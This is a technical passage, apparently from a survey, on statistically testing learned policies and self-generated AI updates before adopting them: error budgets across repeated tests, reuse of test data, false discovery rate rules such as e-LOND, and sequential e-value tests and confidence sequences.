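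To retry cleanly, developers can move the used test episodes into the training set and collect new ones for the next test. They can then study the old episodes in as much detail as they like. If new episodes are too expensive, they can make better use of their one test by naming several candidates beforehand or by choosing a candidate that the test can measure well.

### Several candidates in one test

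Thomas leaves testing k candidates at δ/k each to future work. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) develop a less conservative version for policies that treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. The score might be a patient's estimated risk or a customer's predicted response to an advertisement. They use 20% of the data to choose cutoffs and 80% to test them. They argue that a single cutoff chosen on so little data is unstable and often fails the test even when better cutoffs exist.

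Their procedure starts with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass. It then considers cutoffs with a larger estimated gain, beginning with those whose estimates are most strongly correlated with the first, and adds each one only if the predicted bounds of the whole group stay above zero. On the test set, the lower bound for cutoff j is

L_j = estimated gain_j − z · (standard error)_j,

with the same z for every cutoff. To find z, the procedure simulates 10,000 sets of random errors with the correlations seen in the data, and takes the value that the largest error in a set exceeds in a fraction δ of the simulations. In large samples, the probability that even one of the bounds is too high is then at most δ.

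This allows a smaller z than dividing δ does, because neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people and their estimates tend to err in the same direction. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.64 for a single candidate and 2.32 for five independent ones, but only about 1.97 for five whose estimates have pairwise correlations of 0.9.

Because the bounds hold simultaneously, the developers can choose any cutoff that passes. Cho and colleagues pick the one with the largest estimated gain on the full dataset. The claim that it beats the baseline remains valid after this choice, but the winner's curse still inflates its estimated gain.

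At δ = 0.05, the procedure passed a cutoff more than twice as often as Thomas's t-test method on two synthetic datasets, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. A version that tests only one candidate made similar gains, so most of this advantage can't come from testing several. Both versions use a regression model to reduce the noise in the estimates. The extra candidates helped most on the synthetic dataset where large groups of people did not respond to treatment.

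Cho and colleagues also simulated the hardest case for a safety test, in which no cutoff beats the baseline and every change is a mistake. When they chose the cutoff with the largest estimated gain and did not test it separately, the resulting policy was worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a held-out test stayed below their stated error levels.

### Choosing a candidate that the test can measure

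Thomas and colleagues predict only whether a policy will pass the later test. Cho and colleagues estimate its probability of passing, and their single-cutoff version multiplies that probability by the estimated gain to choose a candidate. Bastani and colleagues design the whole search around the later test. For each policy, they estimate the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. They then find the policies whose expected gain can't be improved without lowering the expected z-score.

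A trial of text-message reminders for flu vaccination randomly assigned each patient one of 22 messages or none. Bastani and colleagues used data from 474,667 patients to train a model and data from another 203,429 to test it. The model predicted that sending each patient the message it rated best would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test data, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

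Part of the problem was that this policy left little usable test data. It assigns each patient one message, and only about 4.5% of patients in the test set, or some 9,000, had happened to receive that message. The search by Bastani and colleagues keeps some of the original randomness, especially for patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, so more of the test data can be used to evaluate the policy. One resulting policy had a similar estimated gain of 3.5%, significant at the 95% level. Another had about half that gain, significant at the 99% level.

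Bastani and colleagues advise practitioners to choose one policy before evaluating it. In the vaccination study, however, they evaluated the whole range of policies on the test set and seem to have picked these two examples based on the results. The comparison illustrates the trade-off well, but its significance levels aren't guaranteed the way they would be for a single planned test.

Their analysis also shows that a developer can use the test patients' characteristics, such as age and past vaccinations, in the search, but must hold back the messages they received and whether they were then vaccinated. The estimate remains unbiased for the patients in the test set, although a claim about other patients would need a further argument.

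### Repeating the procedure with Daedalus

A system that keeps learning needs many rounds of search and testing. Thomas and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called Daedalus, which keeps a list of accepted policies and repeats three steps:

1. Collect a batch of episodes with the accepted policy that looks best on the training data. Add one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
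2. Search for a candidate and test it, as before.
3. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Daedalus empties the test set only after it adds a policy. After a failed test, it keeps the old test episodes and tests the next candidate on them together with the new batch. This is the limited kind of reuse described above, because a failure doesn't change which policy collects the episodes or how the search works. Until the next acceptance, the candidates therefore depend only on the training episodes, so k tests between one acceptance and the next produce a false acceptance with probability at most kδ.

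The conference paper bounds the probability of at least one false acceptance over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}. This appears to be a misprint, because Thomas's dissertation gives min{1, kδ}, which matches the union bound. The guarantee that Thomas and colleagues claim for Daedalus applies to each test, not to the whole run.

The variant that they recommend in practice, Daedalus2, never empties the test set. This creates a path from the test data back to the policies under test:

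1. The first test set decides whether the first candidate is accepted.
2. That decision determines which policy collects the next batch of episodes.
3. Part of that batch goes into the training set and shapes the second candidate.
4. The second candidate is tested on a set that still contains the first test episodes.

Thomas and colleagues compare reusing the test data to forming a hypothesis from data and then testing it on the same data. They accept the reuse because the test set influences the search only weakly, mainly through a yes or no result. They also see a large benefit in letting the test set keep growing instead of starting again after each acceptance. They expect their concentration inequality to be conservative enough to far outweigh the error from reuse.

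The claim that a yes-or-no test result has little influence on the search holds for a few rounds. After one result the search can take only two paths, so at worst the error probability of the next test doubles. But after five results there are up to 32 paths, and 32 × 0.05 is more than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to judge which accepted policy looks best, so the data influences the search slightly more than a yes or no would. The argument that the test is cautious is even weaker, because it applies only to the concentration inequality. The bootstrap has almost no margin for additional error, and Thomas and colleagues also run Daedalus2 with the bootstrap. Until the policy first changes, however, the initial policy collects all the episodes, so the test results don't influence the candidates and the problem doesn't arise.

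### What the observed error rates show

Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2 at δ = 0.05 on the gridworld, Mountain Car and a digital-marketing problem built from a company's data. They observed no false acceptances on the gridworld or the marketing problem, and on Mountain Car the error rate was below 0.6% for every bound they tried. These low error rates are weak evidence that reusing the test set is harmless.

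The marketing curves average only 10 runs. Zero errors in 10 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false acceptance rate as high as 26%. For the 100 gridworld runs, the corresponding upper limit is 3%.

The Mountain Car error rate is probably per test, since a per-run rate over 100 runs would be a whole-number percentage. Each run had 900 episodes in rounds of 50, which gives 18 tests per run and 1,800 in total. An error rate just under 0.6% per test could therefore mean a false acceptance in up to 10 of the 100 runs.

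The concentration inequality never erred in 100,000 trials on the skewed distribution, so it would have hidden most of the effect of reuse anyway. The low error rates with the bootstrap are more informative, but these tasks also gave the algorithm few chances to err. Thomas and colleagues kept the threshold at the initial policy's performance, which on the gridworld was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Daedalus2 found nearly optimal policies within a few hundred episodes. A false acceptance requires a candidate below the threshold, so even a badly inflated bound rarely causes one once the search has found policies far above it.

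The results therefore apply to tasks where large improvements are easy to find and the bar stays low. A loop that compares each candidate with the incumbent raises the bar every time it accepts one, so more candidates will be close to it, where errors are most likely. Reusing the test set in a simulation like Cho and colleagues', where no policy beats the baseline, would be a much harder test.

### Reusing test data when the environment changes

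Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) made the same choice as Daedalus2 in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. Their algorithm, SPIN, follows the template of "Seldonian" algorithms, which Thomas helped develop. These algorithms use one part of the data to search for a candidate policy and another part to test its safety, and they keep the existing policy if the candidate fails. SPIN is for environments that change gradually, such as a patient whose sensitivity to insulin drifts. It estimates how each policy would have performed in past episodes, fits a trend and forecasts future performance. It accepts a candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound on the existing policy's, with an error level of δ/2 for each bound.

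Chandak and colleagues state that each safety test should ideally use new data. They reuse the old test data because new data for every test would be inefficient, and they argue that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment is stable. On a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons, they measured how often each method put a policy into use that was worse than the existing one. The target was at most 5%:

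| Method | Search / test data | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 75% / 25% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| SPIN | 50% / 50% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| SPIN | 25% / 75% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 50% / 50% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 100% / 0% | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

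Without the safety test, the error rate reaches about 40% when the environment changes. Assuming a stable environment also does harm, especially when change is slow. Faster change makes the estimates noisier, which widens the bounds, so the method keeps the existing policy more often.

The table also shows a trade-off in how much data to set aside for testing. Thomas and colleagues chose their one-fifth to four-fifths split by rule of thumb. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, an even split gave the largest improvement when the environment was stable. When the environment changed, the smallest test set led to the fewest errors but also the smallest improvements, because fewer good candidates passed the test.

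It is harder to tell how much of SPIN's error comes from reusing test data. SPIN made no errors in the stable environment despite the reuse, but it requires two separate bounds not to overlap, and this cautious rule could hide a small effect. Under medium and fast change, its error rate was mostly above 5%. Reuse could have contributed, but so could the bootstrap behind its bounds, which reaches the stated confidence level only as the number of episodes grows. The experiment varied the split, the search objective, the safety test and the treatment of change, but every version of SPIN reused its test data, so the results don't show how many errors new test data would have prevented. They do support the claim that ignoring change does more damage than SPIN's remaining errors.

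## Dividing an error budget over the whole run

Developers who need a run-level guarantee can treat δ as a budget for the whole run and divide it among the tests. Each test's share is called its error level, and the shares must sum to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false acceptance is then at most δ, however strongly the tests are correlated. Each test must still be valid on its own, so its episodes must not have influenced the candidate. The safest way to ensure this is to draw new episodes for every test.

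### A known number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the error budget equally among the tests. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, each test gets 0.0005. In the running example, a policy with a true success rate of exactly 90% scores 930 or more out of 1,000 with probability 0.00057, and 931 or more with probability 0.00038. The pass mark therefore rises from 916 to 931. The chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 tests is then at most 3.8%, rather than 5%, because no whole-number pass mark gives exactly 0.0005.

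Good policies are also less likely to pass. A policy with a true success rate of 92% has about a 70% chance of reaching 916 successes, but only about an 11% chance of reaching 931.

The pass mark rises slowly as tests are added:

| Number of tests | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark out of 1,000 | 916 | 925 | 931 | 936 | 940 |

With k tests, the margin in Hoeffding's formula becomes √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ). To keep the margin at 3.9 percentage points, developers need 1,000 episodes for a single test, about 2,540 per test for 100 tests and about 4,070 per test for 10,000. Because ln(k/δ) = ln k + ln(1/δ), each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds about 770 episodes per test.

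If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction allows a slightly higher level of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k), or 0.000513 for 100 tests, but the pass mark stays at 931.

### An open-ended run

Developers often don't know how many candidates a run will produce. Equal shares require a maximum number of tests, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) explains for clinical trials that add treatments over time. Unequal shares do not, because an infinite series can have a finite sum. Two common choices for the error level of test t are

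δ_t = δ / (t(t+1)) and δ_t = 6δ / (π²t²).

In the first series, 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the first T levels add up to δ(1 − 1/(T+1)). The second series stays within δ because the inverse squares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to π²/6. Since neither total exceeds δ, the guarantee holds however long the run lasts. Statisticians call this method alpha-spending. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, describe it as an online version of the Bonferroni correction.

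If the developers do know the maximum number of tests K, they can also use the harmonic schedule δ/(t·H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The table gives the error level in each round for δ = 0.05, with the pass mark out of 1,000 in brackets:

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 100 tests | 0.0005 (931) | 0.0005 (931) | 0.0005 (931) |
| Harmonic, 100 tests | 0.0096 (923) | 0.00096 (929) | 0.000096 (935) |
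| δ/(t(t+1)), no maximum | 0.025 (919) | 0.00045 (931) | 0.0000050 (940) |
| 6δ/(π²t²), no maximum | 0.030 (918) | 0.00030 (932) | 0.0000030 (941) |

Under δ/(t(t+1)), a policy with a true success rate of 94% almost always passes in round 1. Its chance of passing falls to about 90% in round 10, 53% in round 100 and 16% in round 1,000. With equal shares for 100 tests, it would be about 90% in every round. Compared with equal shares, δ/(t(t+1)) gives each test a larger share of δ for the first nine rounds, and 6δ/(π²t²) does so for the first seven. After that, both give smaller shares, which makes the tests stricter. This is a drawback if improvements shrink during training, because the tests become strictest when the gains they need to detect are smallest.

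*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls the end state "alpha-death", when the levels are so low that almost nothing passes. Running more episodes per test can delay it. Keeping Hoeffding's margin at 3.9 points takes about 4,080 episodes in round 100 and 5,600 in round 1,000, so the number needed again grows only with the logarithm of the round number.

Another remedy is to recycle error levels. In one version that Tian and Ramdas analyse, a test that accepts its candidate adds its level to the next test's. If round 1 accepts at 0.025, round 2 gets 0.025 + 0.0083 = 0.033. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a correct acceptance uses none of the permitted error, and a false one means the run has already failed. In Tian and Ramdas' simulations, the gain was small unless the real improvements came close together at the start. Their more powerful methods require the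 tests to be independent or to depend only on their near neighbours.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget for the whole run. Their procedure has five steps:

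1. Generate candidates and screen them on development data.
2. Freeze the chosen candidate, the incumbent and the rules of the test.
3. Reserve an error level δ_k for the k-th confirmation test before looking at its data.
4. Score both versions on the same newly drawn tasks, and accept the candidate only if it passes at level δ_k.
5. Record δ_k as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off early.

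For pass/fail tasks, one of Wu and colleagues' tests counts only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. Suppose the candidate wins W of these and loses L. If it is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each one. The test computes the probability of at least W heads in W + L fair coin tosses and accepts the candidate if this is at most δ_k. This test requires fixing the number of tasks in advance. For evaluations that may stop early, they use an e-process and accept the candidate once it reaches 1/δ_k.

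The index k counts confirmation tests, not proposals. If screening sends only 10 of 100 proposals to confirmation, the tenth test is run at level 0.00045, whereas the hundredth would be run at 0.0000050 if every proposal were tested. Screening uses none of the budget because it can't put a candidate into service. Wu and colleagues originally called this rule Confirm-Triggered Harmonic Spending, although the series they used, 6δ/(π²k²), is not harmonic. The current version of the paper uses δ/(k(k+1)) in its main experiments and describes the rule as ordinary alpha-spending applied to the tests that take place.

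In one simulation, each run adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When changes were accepted after screening on eight tasks alone, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With confirmation tests and a shared error budget, no run did. The final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% versus 75.8%), but this took 8.9 times as much evaluation. Confirming every candidate at a level of 0.05, without a shared budget, also produced no errors and took less evaluation, so the reduction in errors here came from confirmation rather than the shared budget.

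In four artificial settings where Wu and colleagues knew the true effect of every change, a shared error budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, since at most one of 2,000 runs accepted a harmful change even without the budget. Runs with a budget ended with lower performance in all four settings. In the two settings with the smallest gains, they accepted about 0.3 real improvements on average, compared with 1.3 for runs without a budget.

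Part of that loss came from the choice of test. The test had a 29% chance of accepting one small improvement at a level of 0.05, and a 5% chance at the level of the tenth confirmation. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible test with the same 512 observations would reach 73% and 15%. Even that test would need more data to detect this improvement reliably at the lower level.

### What the experiments certified

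Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds they trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates and chose the copy with the highest development accuracy. They then drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a separate pool of 49,968:

| Confirmation | Error level | Only candidate correct | Only incumbent correct | Change in accuracy | Decision |
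|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3,941 | 954 | +11.95 points | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 401 | 405 | −0.02 points | Reject |

The first update is a certified improvement in accuracy on the pool. On another 12,804 images, not used in either decision, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate was 0.4 points better on the development data but only 0.04 points better on the additional images. Testing each candidate at 0.05 would have led to the same two decisions, and two tests are too few to show whether the long-run error rate is correct.

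The paper's earlier learning experiments no longer count as certified, and Wu and colleagues now call them exploratory. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, the average gains were 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired training runs and 2.22 points over 30, but every lower bound shown was negative. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the lower bounds were also negative with up to 19 paired runs.

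Changes were reported as accepted in rounds 6 and 21 of an earlier ImageNet-100 run. Wu and colleagues rechecked the round 21 change, assuming 10 or 12 independent observations between −1 and 1. The average was 0.606, but the Hoeffding lower bound was between −0.34 and −0.23, depending on the sample size and spending schedule. These updates may still have been improvements, but the evidence was too weak to certify them.

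### Numbering every audit

Because the levels fall with each test, developers may be tempted to restart the schedule at t = 1, perhaps after a rejection, after rolling back a faulty version or when they change how they generate candidates. If they restarted δ/(t(t+1)) after every test, each candidate would get a level of 0.025. The probability of at least one false acceptance in a hundred independent tests of policies exactly at the required threshold would then be 1 − 0.975^100, or 92%.

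To prevent this, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) numbers every audit event in one global sequence, which rejections, rollbacks and changes of search strategy do not reset. The sequence also includes tests for replacing the reference version, an older version used to check that updates don't damage important abilities. Without such tests, a team could repeatedly adopt a slightly worse reference and lose a lot of performance, even though no single update appeared to cause much harm.

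For event j with R metrics, Lonkar's scheme allocates 3δ/(π²j²R) to each metric's evaluation and the same amount to checking its automatic scorer against a trusted procedure, such as human grading. These amounts add up to δ over all metrics and events. Each event needs new samples for both the evaluation and the check.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each. When the automatic scorer overrated candidates by 0.25, a version of the scheme without the scorer check accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the full scheme never did. The full scheme accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial candidates with 5,000 samples for each purpose, depending on the scorer's bias, and all of them with 20,000. The simulation supports checking the scorer but doesn't test the benefit of a global index, and Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

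### Limiting the share of false acceptances

A team that can tolerate a few bad updates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false acceptances among all acceptances:

FDR = E[ V / max(A, 1) ],

where A is the number of acceptances and V the number of false ones. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, control it with a rule called e-LOND. It requires an e-value for each candidate, which is a measure of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 if the candidate is not an improvement. The error level for round t is

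δ_t = δ · γ_t · (A_{t−1} + 1),

where the weights γ_t add up to at most 1 and A_{t−1} is the number of earlier acceptances. The rule accepts the candidate if its e-value E_t is at least 1/δ_t.

Under e-LOND, each acceptance raises the levels of later tests. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and δ = 0.05, a run-level test in round 100 requires an e-value of 202,000. With 20 earlier acceptances, e-LOND requires about 9,600 in that round.

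The proof adds up how much each false acceptance contributes to the final proportion. An acceptance in round i means that the final number of acceptances is at least A_{i−1} + 1, so a false one contributes at most 1/(A_{i−1} + 1). It also requires δ_i E_i to be at least 1, so the contribution is at most

δ_i E_i / (A_{i−1} + 1) = δ · γ_i · E_i.

The number of earlier acceptances cancels out. If candidate i is not an improvement, E_i has an expected value of at most 1, so the candidate's expected contribution is at most δγ_i. These expected contributions add up to at most δ over the run, whether or not the tests are independent.

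Xu and Ramdas prove this for a time fixed in advance. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) extends the guarantee to the highest proportion reached at any point, so the guarantee also holds when a team uses the results to decide when to end the run. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) gives a more powerful version of e-LOND that still allows any dependence between tests. Gao and colleagues use a related rule in TRUST, their procedure for self-improving agents.

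Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, used e-LOND to decide whether to replace one model with another. In simulated streams of 500 candidates, 5% of them real improvements, e-LOND accepted 62% of the improvements and a run-level rule accepted 42%. A third rule, e-LORD, introduced in *e-GAI* (2025), accepted 89%, but it requires each e-value to be valid given everything that happened before. The observed false discovery rate was below 0.1% for every rule. When no candidate was an improvement and each was tested without correcting for the number of tests, 99.9% of runs had at least one false acceptance by the 500th test.

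The guarantee covers only the population the test data come from. In another of Guo's simulations, a model had to improve in two environments, but e-LOND used data from only one. It controlled errors for that environment, yet on average 62% of the accepted models failed the two-environment requirement.

Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense when accepted updates will be tested further, or when the team can quickly detect and undo a bad one. Xu and Ramdas give the example of screening drug candidates before more extensive studies. It also suits a long series of minor prompt changes, where rejecting many useful ones may do more harm than keeping a few useless ones. The rate doesn't measure severity, though. If one of 20 accepted updates is a false discovery, the proportion is 5% whether that update is disastrous or merely useless.

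When one bad policy could do serious harm, as in propofol dosing, the team still needs run-level control. If no candidate is an improvement, run-level control and false discovery rate control give the same guarantee, because every acceptance is false and even one makes the proportion of false acceptances 100%. A low false discovery rate gives little assurance about the final policy, which may be one of the false acceptances.

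### Why a budget can't correct for adaptive dependence

Both the union bound and e-LOND allow any dependence between tests, but neither covers policies designed using the data they are tested on. Dividing the error budget is enough if developers train 100 policies on other data and then score them all on the same 1,000 episodes, but not if they write the 50th policy after studying how the 49th failed on those episodes. The 50th test's false acceptance probability may then be far above its error level, and its e-value may have an expected value above 1.

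Xu and Ramdas give data reuse, including testing many policies on old data, as one reason to use a rule that allows dependence. But in an appendix they say they don't assume the hypotheses are chosen adaptively, and they treat adaptive data analysis as a complementary problem. Park et al. (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, recommend e-LOND for successive updates and note that self-improving systems often evaluate these updates on the same pool. The recommendation is sound if the updates don't depend on earlier results from that pool.

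The majority-vote attack showed that dividing δ by the number of tests can't correct for adaptive dependence. Guo's simulation of reused evidence shows a milder case, where dividing by the number of variants would roughly work. Every candidate was exactly at the boundary of acceptability. When the candidate was fixed before the test, the false acceptance rate was 0.05%. When the same data were used to select the best of 64 variants and then test it, the rate was 3.8%, or 73 times as high. Testing the selected variant on new data brought the rate back to 0.06%. The increase is close to what 64 separate tests would cause, so an error budget that counted every variant would have roughly covered it. That count would not have been available if the variants had been written in response to the test results.

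A fixed pool of tasks can support repeated valid tests of a narrower claim about how well a candidate performs on the pool itself. If the candidate is frozen before tasks are drawn at random from the pool, the draws are a fair sample of the pool even if earlier tests used the same tasks. Wu and colleagues rely on this in their ImageNet-100 run. A candidate that has memorised the pool's answers would correctly pass such a test but could still fail on other tasks.

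For claims about the wider population, collecting new data for each test multiplies the number of episodes by much more than correcting for multiple tests does. Giving each of 100 tests its own set of 1,000 episodes, instead of reusing one set, raises the total from 1,000 to 100,000. Correcting for the 100 tests while keeping Hoeffding's margin at 3.9 points raises it further, to about 254,000 with equal shares of the error budget or 344,000 with the open-ended schedule δ/(t(t+1)).

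## Deciding when to stop an evaluation

In the tests so far, the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. But episodes usually arrive one at a time, and some take a lot of work, such as robot trials where a person has to reset the scene after every attempt. Developers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, or add more episodes if it isn't. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it invalidates a fixed-confidence bound even if the policy never changes and every episode is new.

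### Checking a 5% test as the results arrive

Suppose a policy's true success rate is exactly at the 90% bar. The developers plan 1,000 episodes but run a 5% test after every 100, and accept the policy the first time it passes. Each check on its own has a 5% chance of a false acceptance, but the policy gets ten chances. Because each check includes all the earlier episodes, the results are correlated, so the total error stays below the 40% of ten independent tests. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, lists these error rates for a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced looks:

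| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false rejection | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

A "rejection" here means rejecting the null hypothesis that the policy does not exceed the bar, so a false rejection means wrongly accepting the policy. One-sided tests like the developers' have somewhat lower false-rejection rates for any finite number of looks.

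The chance of a false acceptance eventually reaches 100%, even if we count only the looks after 1,000 episodes, 100,000 episodes, 10 million and so on. Each of these looks uses a hundred times as much data as the one before, so the earlier episodes make up only 1% of it and the correlation between neighbouring results is just 0.1. Each look therefore has an almost independent 5% chance of a false acceptance, and with unlimited looks a false acceptance is certain. Hoeffding's wider margin makes this take much longer but doesn't prevent it, because the margin shrinks at the same rate as the random error.

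Repeated checking is certain to produce a false pass eventually only if the policy's true rate is exactly at the bar. If the true rate is below the bar, say 89%, the average settles near 89% and the chance of passing shrinks as the data grow. But when developers compare a candidate with the incumbent, any change that has no effect puts the candidate exactly at the bar, and such changes are common.

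A more careful stopping rule may not help much. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated users who stopped only when the result was significant at the 5% level and they had already reached the sample size that a formula recommended for the effect seen so far. With 10,000 observations, their error rate was more than twice the stated 5%. Adding episodes after a result narrowly misses the threshold causes the same problem, because the developers would have stopped if the first result had been better.

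### Planned interim looks

Clinical trials have long dealt with repeated testing by planning a few looks at the data and using a stricter significance level at each. For an overall error rate of 5%, Pocock's method uses a level of 2.94% at each of two looks, 1.58% at each of five, or 1.06% at each of ten. These levels are higher than 5% divided by the number of looks because successive looks share data.

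Pocock applies the five-look rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it did not reach the 1.58% level required by the rule, so Pocock considered the result interesting but inconclusive.

The threshold for stopping need not be the same at every look. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, compares several rules for a trial with three looks. Pocock's rule requires a difference of 2.29 standard errors each time. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 3.47, then 2.45, then 2.00. It makes early stopping difficult, but if the trial runs to the end, the last threshold is only slightly stricter than the 1.96 of a single test. A spending function sets how much of δ the trial may have used by each stage,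 so the number and timing of looks need not be fixed in advance. Even then, the results must not influence when the next look happens.

Planned looks are a good choice when developers know the largest number of episodes they can run. But the final look uses up the last of the error level, so a team with an inconclusive result can't simply collect more data.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

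A test that allows unlimited looks can start from a gambling game. A gambler begins with a wealth of 1 and bets on each episode that the policy will succeed, at odds that would be fair if its true success rate were exactly the bar b. After episode n, with score X_n between 0 and 1, the wealth becomes

E_n = E_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n (X_n − b)).

The stake λ_n lies between 0 and 1/b, which keeps the wealth from going negative. The gambler can change the stake each episode but must set it before seeing that episode's result.

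If the null hypothesis is true, then J ≤ b, so the expected value of each factor, 1 + λ_n(J − b), is at most 1. The gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the stakes and whenever the game ends. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process. If the wealth grows large, either the gambler has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the luck:

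P( E_n ≥ 1/δ for some n ) ≤ δ if the null hypothesis is true.

For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches at least 20. Their expected wealth after any number of episodes is still at most 1. If q is the probability that they have reached 20 by then, their expected wealth is at least 20q, because wealth is never negative. So 20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 0.05. This holds for any number of episodes, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 0.05.

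The tester can therefore check after every episode and accept the policy as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The tester can also safely give up on a poor candidate early, because stopping while the wealth is below 20 never leads to acceptance.

The stake affects how quickly a good policy passes. With b = 0.9 and a stake of 5/9, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.056 and each failure halves it. For a policy with a true success rate of 95%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

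0.95 · ln(1.056) + 0.05 · ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0167

per episode. Reaching ln 20 ≈ 3.0 takes about 180 episodes. A policy with a true rate of 92% tends to lose money at this stake, because it fails too often. A stake of 2/9 multiplies the wealth by 1.022 after a success and 0.8 after a failure. The 92% policy then needs about 1,260 episodes, but the 95% policy needs about 310 instead of 180.

The gambler can handle both cases without knowing the true rate. They can split the initial wealth among several stakes and add up the results, since a sum of unfavourable games is still unfavourable, or they can adjust the stake as results come in.

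In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) compared the two approaches in simulated studies with 100 looks at the data and no real effect. Repeating an unadjusted 5% test gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, while their e-value procedure gave one in 2.2%. The second rate was below 5% partly because Ville's inequality also allows for errors after the hundredth look, when these studies stopped. Allowing for those later errors makes the test less likely to detect a real improvement within a fixed number of episodes.

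### From a bet to a confidence sequence

The same game gives a lower confidence bound. Imagine a separate gambler for every possible bar b, all watching the same episodes. After n episodes, the lower bound L_n is the smallest b whose gambler has not yet reached 1/δ. The bound can exceed the true performance J only if the gambler betting against J itself has reached 1/δ, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to δ. So

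fixed sample size: for every n, P( L_n ≤ J ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: P( for every n, L_n ≤ J ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the key difference is that the bound holds for every n at once with the stated probability, so a tester can compute it after each episode and stop after any of them.

A bet based on Hoeffding's inequality makes it easy to compare the widths. For a fixed stake λ, the gambler who bets against the true J has wealth

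exp( λ · n · (mean − J) − nλ²/8 ).

While this stays below 1/δ, the observed mean exceeds J by less than

ln(1/δ) / (λn) + λ/8.

If we choose λ to minimise this margin at 1,000 episodes, the margin there is 3.9 percentage points, exactly the same as Hoeffding's margin for a fixed sample. Hoeffding's formula has enough slack to cover the simultaneous guarantee without widening the margin at that one sample size. At other sample sizes the margin is wider than Hoeffding's, and because of the term λ/8 it never falls below 1.9 points.

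Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop sequences whose widths shrink to zero. One way to get such a sequence is to spread the initial wealth over a continuous range of stakes, which gives the margin

√( 2(V + ρ) · ln(1 + √((V + ρ)/ρ) / (2δ)) ) / n, with V = n/4.

The constant ρ sets the sample size at which the sequence is relatively tightest. For δ = 0.05 and ρ = 38, a choice suited to about 1,000 episodes, the margins in percentage points are:

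| Episodes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, sample size fixed in advance | 12.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| Confidence sequence, one stake | 21.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Confidence sequence, range of stakes | 18.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

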